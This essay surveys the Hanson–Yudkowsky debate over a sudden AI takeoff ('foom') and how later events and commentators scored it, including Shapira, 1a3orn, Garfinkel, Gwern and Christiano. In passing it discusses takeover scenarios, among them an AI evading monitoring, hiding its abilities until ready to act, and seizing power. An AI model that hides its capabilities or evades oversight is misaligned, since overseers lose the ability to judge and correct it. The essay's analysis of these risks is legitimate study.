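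Hanson had already offered some support for that middle step in April 2023. He argued that developers would design AIs to fit roles shaped for humans, and that people also deceive and behave oddly under unusual conditions, which is why organisations test them. He complained that his critics presumed future humans would share more of their values than AIs would, but could hardly explain why. A fairly obvious reason is that future humans will probably still have human bodies and emotions and grow up among other humans. Learning from human writing shows only that language models can imitate human values, and Carlsmith asks whether they would act on them.

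### Shapira's objections and the 2024 debate

Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*, objected to Hanson's method in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* (March 2023). He gave the example of the United States accidentally dropping a 100-megaton bomb on New York. To judge whether it would kill everyone on Earth, a sensible person would work out the effects of the blast, not consult the history of economic growth. Shapira suspected that nobody can tell which historical trend is relevant without first working through the causes, and by then the trend adds little.

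Hanson replied in the comments that Shapira had offered no other way of estimating how fast things would go. Shapira answered that there are probably fairly simple AI designs that can plan their way to almost any goal, and saw no reason why the path to them should be long. This suggests a mechanism but gives no rate, and it doesn't explain why one project would get there far ahead of the others. Shapira's bomb example shows that a trend can't rule out foom, but Shapira largely failed to provide the rival estimate Hanson had demanded.

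Hanson also accused Shapira of assuming the conclusion, because an AI becomes too clever for its owners only after it fooms, so its cleverness can't explain why they missed the early stages. A commenter replied that carelessness would be enough, since developers had no agreed measure of dangerous abilities and no automatic switch to stop training when a model passed some limit. Hanson answered that businesses track their revenue closely and would soon notice unhappy customers. But another commenter recalled two security flaws that had threatened much of the internet. Heartbleed went undiscovered for about two years and Log4Shell for about seven. These cases are a good reason to doubt that standard testing catches everything, but weaker evidence that owners would overlook an enormous rise in ability, which is easier to notice than a mistake in a few lines of code.

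Hanson and Shapira debated for two hours in July 2024. In *Robin Hanson and Liron Shapira Debate AI X-Risk*, Shapira put the chance of an AI catastrophe at around 50 percent and said Hanson put it below 1 percent. *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis* contains a transcript of the main exchanges, with Shapira's commentary.

By then Hanson had seven conditions, including a new one, that no other AI would notice the power grab and resist it. If each had an even chance and all were independent, the chance of all seven would be 0.5^7, or about 0.8 percent. Shapira objected that the conditions are not independent, because an AI that improves a millionfold and has goals of its own is much more likely to evade monitoring than an ordinary one. If the first condition has an even chance and each of the other six has a 90 percent chance once the earlier ones hold (again, invented numbers),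 the chance of all seven is about 27 percent. Hanson accepted the logic but asked what underlying event would make the conditions occur together. Shapira answered that a rapid rise in general intelligence would, but Hanson doubted that intelligence could be separated from the overall capacity of the economy.

Hanson also expected shared growth because he thought diffusion, the spread of inventions to new users, had usually mattered more to innovation than invention itself. He concluded that a small part of the world grows best by trading with the rest. Shapira replied that diffusion inside one giant AI would take less than a millisecond. This is a good reply, but it applies only to ideas the AI already has, and a project would still need to keep up with everything invented outside it.

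Hanson's main measure of progress was the share of jobs that AI could do more cheaply than people. He thought it "not at all crazy" that humans would still be better at some jobs in 2100. He would look more closely if the rate of automation and the revenue of the companies supplying it clearly rose, and he expected any acceleration to take about five years. Shapira compared this to tigers waiting for signs of the Industrial Revolution, when their genes would need hundreds of thousands of years to adapt. Hanson answered that animals have no institutions for monitoring threats. But job figures give poor warning of foom, because a project that kept its gains secret might automate few jobs until it was far ahead.

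### What changed

| Claim | Status | Date and source |
|---|---|---|
| A deadly foom has less than a 1 percent chance | Kept from 2008 | April 2023, *What are reasonable AI fears* |
| Work on control should mostly wait for real systems | Kept from 2019 | March 2023, "AI Risk, Again" |
| Architecture substantially affects performance | Revised from 2014 | May 2022, *Foom Update* |
| The next economy doubles every few months or faster, after a transition of about a decade | Revised from 2008 | March 2023, "AI Risk, Again" |
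| Control rents of two to four times today's would be tolerable | Newly stressed | March 2023, "AI Risk, Again" |
| Fear of change could bring progress to a halt | Newly stressed | April 2023, *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* |
| Separate legal and financial systems for AIs are dangerous | Newly stressed | July 2024, *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis* |

Hanson did change his views on AI architecture and growth, but both changes have limits. In 2024 he still doubted that rearranging a human brain without changing its size would bring big gains, so his concession about AI architecture did not extend to minds in general. His growth forecast became slower as AI advanced. In 2008 he had expected the economy to double every week to month, after a transition of a few years at most. He based the forecast on economic history, so impressive chatbots gave him no reason to speed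 it up.

The claims Hanson newly stressed mostly develop older ones. By 2024, for example, he had turned his 2008 point about AIs needing courts and property rights into advice that humans and AIs should share the same laws, employers and financial systems. He thought AIs that became more powerful would then have more ties to humans and less reason to kill them. Shapira replied that a much stronger group can shut a weaker one out of its institutions, citing Jews in wartime Poland. Hanson agreed that laws can change suddenly, and said that anyone planning a long stay in a country would have to judge how long its rule of law would last.

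## Whom did the deep-learning era prove right?

Hanson and Yudkowsky never agreed on a test that would settle their dispute, so later readers have searched the debate for smaller predictions that events could confirm or refute. Some concluded that Hanson had done better, while others, including Yudkowsky himself, thought Yudkowsky had.

### A scorecard for the debate

The most detailed attempt is *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, published in 2023 by a LessWrong writer called 1a3orn. To avoid picking only predictions that suited one side, 1a3orn drew them all from the collected debate and kept those for which there was now strong evidence either way. 1a3orn gave a point to the man whose believers would have been much less surprised by later events, and thought five predictions were fairly easy to judge.

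| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | 1a3orn's call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a hand-built database of facts, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Which will come first, AI or ems? | AI | Ems, by a small margin | Yudkowsky |
| Will AIs find it easy to share what they have learned? | No | Yes, as designs converge | Hanson |
| Will improvements to one AI help others? | Mostly not | Yes | Hanson |
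| Does progress depend more on algorithms or on computing power? | Algorithms | Computing power | Hanson |

After building EURISKO, Douglas Lenat decided that AIs learn slowly mainly because they know so little, so he moved on to Cyc. His team entered facts about the world by hand as logical statements, and by 2023 the company behind Cyc claimed to have 25 million of them. Hanson admired the collection's size and expected serious AI projects to import it. Yudkowsky thought Cyc understood almost nothing about the real world. He suggested replacing every English word in an AI's database with a meaningless symbol and seeing what the AI could still do. A chess program would play as well as before, but Cyc would retain little beyond some simple mathematics.

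By 2011 Hanson had acknowledged that Cyc might have too little knowledge, or the wrong kind. Language models have since far outdone Cyc without needing its database. Hanson was wrong about how an AI would acquire its content, but that doesn't show that content is unimportant.

Yudkowsky was plainly closer to right than Hanson about ems, since AI has advanced quickly while brain emulation seemed about as distant in 2023 as in 2008. 1a3orn gave him only a little credit for this, because both men had been very unsure about dates.

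Whether AIs can share what they learn bears more directly on foom. Yudkowsky imagined two AIs of the same design that each see an apple for the first time. Each forms its own concept of the apple and builds further ideas on it, so their thoughts are "effectively written in a different language". Hanson replied that new technologies usually start in many styles and settle on one. AI designs did converge, first on neural networks and then largely on a single type, the transformer. Developers can now connect a language model to a system that handles images, or blend two versions of an image generator by averaging the numbers inside them.

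Several commenters thought 1a3orn had this backwards. Averaging works only if the models started from the same point and shared their early training, and developers usually train a new language model from scratch. There is no easy way to merge two models that have learned different facts into one that has learned both. Other commenters replied that a model can be trained on another model's outputs, and that hobbyists were already using OpenAI's GPT-4 to improve smaller models this way. So Yudkowsky was largely right that learned content is hard to copy directly, but foom depends on whether rivals can catch up, and training on outputs helps them do that.

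1a3orn considered Hanson "entirely correct" that improvements would spread, because a better transformer helps with speech, text and images. That seems too generous to Hanson, since the improvements that spread were mostly discoveries that human researchers published or that other companies could work out. Yudkowsky was talking about changes that an AI makes to its own code, which its owners might keep to themselves.

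Yudkowsky was most clearly wrong about computing power. He estimated that a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human's. Hanson thought AI succeeded when hardware became cheap enough for people to apply old methods "more vigorously". This is roughly how the deep-learning boom began in 2012. AlexNet, an image-recognition network, ran on graphics chips, which let its makers train a much larger network than before in about a week. According to 1a3orn, the computing power used in machine-learning runs then doubled every six months until 2020. Those sixteen doublings increased it about 65,000-fold.

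Some readers still defended Yudkowsky on this point. One argued that people in 2008 would have made rapid progress if they had been given the main research papers of the 2010s, even without the hardware. Another pointed out that a laptop can run a fairly good language model once someone has trained it, so perhaps only learning, and not thinking, takes a lot of computing power. 1a3orn replied that models of that size were much less capable than the best ones, and that learning is a big part of intelligence. A design that needs only a desktop computer may still exist. But Yudkowsky's estimate was a poor guide to how people would build AI, and a project that needs an enormous data centre can't easily grow unnoticed in a basement.

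1a3orn found other questions harder to judge, including whether AI needs the knowledge that people have accumulated. AlphaGo Zero learned Go without it, but DeepMind's later StarCraft II program began by learning from human players, and language models learn from a large share of everything people have written. 1a3orn leaned towards Hanson if language models are the better guide to future AI, but did not think either man could claim victory.

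Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how many insights separate ordinary programs from human-level AI. Yudkowsky had suggested about ten, or possibly one or two, while Hanson expected progress to need thousands of small ones. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described GPT-4 as a hundred little improvements on GPT-3, which sounds more like Hanson's view. But a commenter thought the main difference between the two models was more computing power, and noted that the central idea of the transformer was very simple.

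1a3orn thought that Hanson had done a little better overall, but that reasonable verdicts could range from a tie to a clear win for Hanson. 1a3orn also gave Hanson credit for using ordinary economics to predict that AI designs would converge and that improvements would spread, whereas Yudkowsky had relied on his own theories about human evolution and misjudged computing power.

Hanson leads by only one point, however, and two of his three points, on sharing content and on sharing improvements, owe a lot to the same event, the convergence on transformers. Counting them as one would tie the score at two all. None of the five predictions is about foom itself. A later reviewer wrote that if people still disagree, after a prediction's time has passed, about whether it came true, it may have been astrology all along. That criticism is fair for the prediction about the number of insights, but not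 for the one about Cyc.

### The case for Yudkowsky

In a September 2021 chat published as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, Yudkowsky said that reality had proved "way to the further Eliezer side of Eliezer along the Eliezer-Robin spectrum". He had been unpleasantly surprised by how little complexity an AI needed before it began to generalise and how fast it improved with more computing power. In a later discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, he said that Hanson had not thought anything like GPT-3 should exist, because Hanson expected AI to need separate training for many specific domains.

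Yudkowsky also recalled telling Hanson that people can design cars even though their brains contain no "Car Design Cortex". 1a3orn searched the collected debate for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and could not find the argument. Yudkowsky did argue there that an AI able to do biology research like a human would need a mind that could learn many other jobs too, but he was predicting that such an AI would have broad abilities, not that its design would be simple.

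Yudkowsky therefore deserves less credit for foreseeing GPT-3 than he claimed, but Hanson may still have been wrong. Hanson's 2014 argument depended on a broadly capable system needing thousands of good modules. A large language model may well contain thousands of separate skills, but its developers didn't have to build them one by one. One training method improved many of them together, which makes a sudden, general rise in ability easier to imagine than Hanson had suggested.

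Surprised by how much AI had improved through scale, Yudkowsky also changed his forecast. He could now imagine systems reaching human level or somewhat beyond without any recursive self-improvement, and he thought it more plausible than before that AI would spend a while at that level before a foom began. The fast progress he cited against Hanson had therefore arrived without recursive self-improvement, the mechanism he had argued for in 2008.

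In *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* (2022), the researcher Ben Garfinkel argued that people should not give Yudkowsky's estimates more weight than those of other smart people who had thought hard about AI risk. He listed several of Yudkowsky's predictions that he considered overconfident, including foom, and admitted that he had chosen unflattering examples.

Garfinkel thought Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting foom were too weak to support such an extreme forecast. One of them was that a person's genome takes up less than a gigabyte. Garfinkel was willing to suppose that about ten million lines of code could be enough to produce a system with a person's abilities, but he replied that computing power might still be the main obstacle to building one. This is a good reply, because a short program can need an enormous amount of computation. Garfinkel also criticized Hanson on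 some points, calling Cyc a dead end and saying in the comments that Hanson had overstated the importance of having many modules.

The essayist Gwern, replying to Garfinkel, was amazed that anyone could see deep learning as a strong vindication of Hanson. Simple, general designs that fit in a few dozen lines of code had taken over whole fields where experts used to build a separate model for each problem. That is strong evidence for Yudkowsky on architecture. But Gwern also counted vast increases in computing power as part of Yudkowsky's picture, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a human-level mind running on a 1996 desktop. Another commenter still expected AI to advance in sudden jumps and did not think a decade of progress without a foom had disproved this.

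### From Hanson to Christiano

The blogger Scott Alexander set Hanson aside for a different reason. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), he wrote that Hanson had expected AI to begin with ems, which now looked less likely, and that this probably made Hanson's position less relevant. In Alexander's view, Paul Christiano had become the main defender of gradual progress. Alexander was right about the ems, but Hanson's 2014 argument against foom was about ordinary software and did not depend on ems coming first.

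Christiano made his gradualism testable by predicting that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years requires average growth of about 19 percent a year. World output has not grown at anything like that rate, so the test remains open. Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. A commenter on *reevaluating agi ruin in 2026*, a look back at a list of Yudkowsky's arguments for expecting disaster, recalled agreeing with Christiano's predictions after reading his reasons.

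Christiano also answered Yudkowsky's comparison between chimpanzees and humans. He argued that evolution had not selected chimpanzees for skill at science or technology, so a small change could bring a huge gain. Alexander compared this to a company that makes excellent products for years before anyone there thinks to hire a sales department. But AI companies are already looking for every change that would make their systems more useful, so they are less likely to miss such an easy gain. Alexander came to think the chimpanzee comparison deserved little weight.

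Yudkowsky replied that steady progress can still surprise the world. Alexander illustrated this with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. A rise from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a minor journal, but a rise from 66 to 200 changes society completely. Regulation could also keep useful AI out of the economy, and an AI might hide its abilities until it was ready to act. In either case, growth figures would give little warning. These points about speed and visibility are good reasons to doubt Christiano's test, but they do not explain why one project would leave the others behind.

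### Self-improvement and locality

By 2026, AI systems were doing a substantial share of AI research. This is much closer to the loop Yudkowsky described than anything that existed in 2022, when Hanson wrote that real systems did almost no self-improvement.

Automating a large share of the work does not necessarily make research much faster, though. Suppose an AI instantly does work that used to fill a quarter of a laboratory's time, while everything else takes as long as before. Research would then go 1 ÷ 0.75, or about 1.33, times as fast. The speed-up becomes much larger only as the remaining human share gets small. If the automated work had filled 90 percent of the time, research would go ten times as fast. This calculation leaves out that a real laboratory could also use the AI to try many more ideas.

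Writing code and running experiments is also different from discovering better methods, and Yudkowsky's argument depends most on discovery. In his comparison with a nuclear pile, what matters is whether each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of the same size, and the share of the work that AI does doesn't measure that.

The evidence on locality favours Hanson more clearly. If one project were starting to foom, its lead should widen, but no project has pulled far ahead of the rest of the world since Hanson remarked in 2022 that the gaps between the best systems were small. Comparisons of public systems can't rule out a larger gap between unreleased ones. Competition among a few rich companies also isn't the broad sharing across the economy that Hanson expected, but it hardly resembles the lone, runaway project of the 2008 debate.

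Self-improvement could also take off at several companies at once. In that case, Hanson might be right about locality but still have badly underestimated how soon AI would overtake people.

### Why the verdicts differ

Much of the disagreement comes from which predictions people count. One commenter on 1a3orn's scorecard thought Yudkowsky had been right to expect very general AI designs and to take short timelines seriously, and Hanson had been right about computing power, huge investment, and large projects that sell their output to the world. The commenter thought nothing else was clear yet. People who care most about how soon AI will arrive will tend to favour Yudkowsky, especially as Hanson thought in 2014 that software might take centuries to rival people, while those asking whether a small team could take over the world will give more weight to the cost of data centres.

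People also treat evidence for one part of foom as evidence for all of it. Fast progress counts against Hanson's expectations about software, but he always accepted that growth could become extremely fast once machines could do most work. AI that speeds up AI research supports Yudkowsky's mechanism, but it doesn't give one project a decisive lead if rival projects have similar AI.

Gwern cited the simplicity of modern AI as evidence for Yudkowsky, but in the same comment he observed that rivals had followed some recent advances quickly, because anyone who hears the basic idea of such a simple algorithm already knows most of it. He thought this made a world with several competing AIs more likely. He did not find this comforting, since several powerful AIs could still be dangerous to people. But such a world is closer to the future Hanson described than to one in which a single AI overtakes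 everything else.
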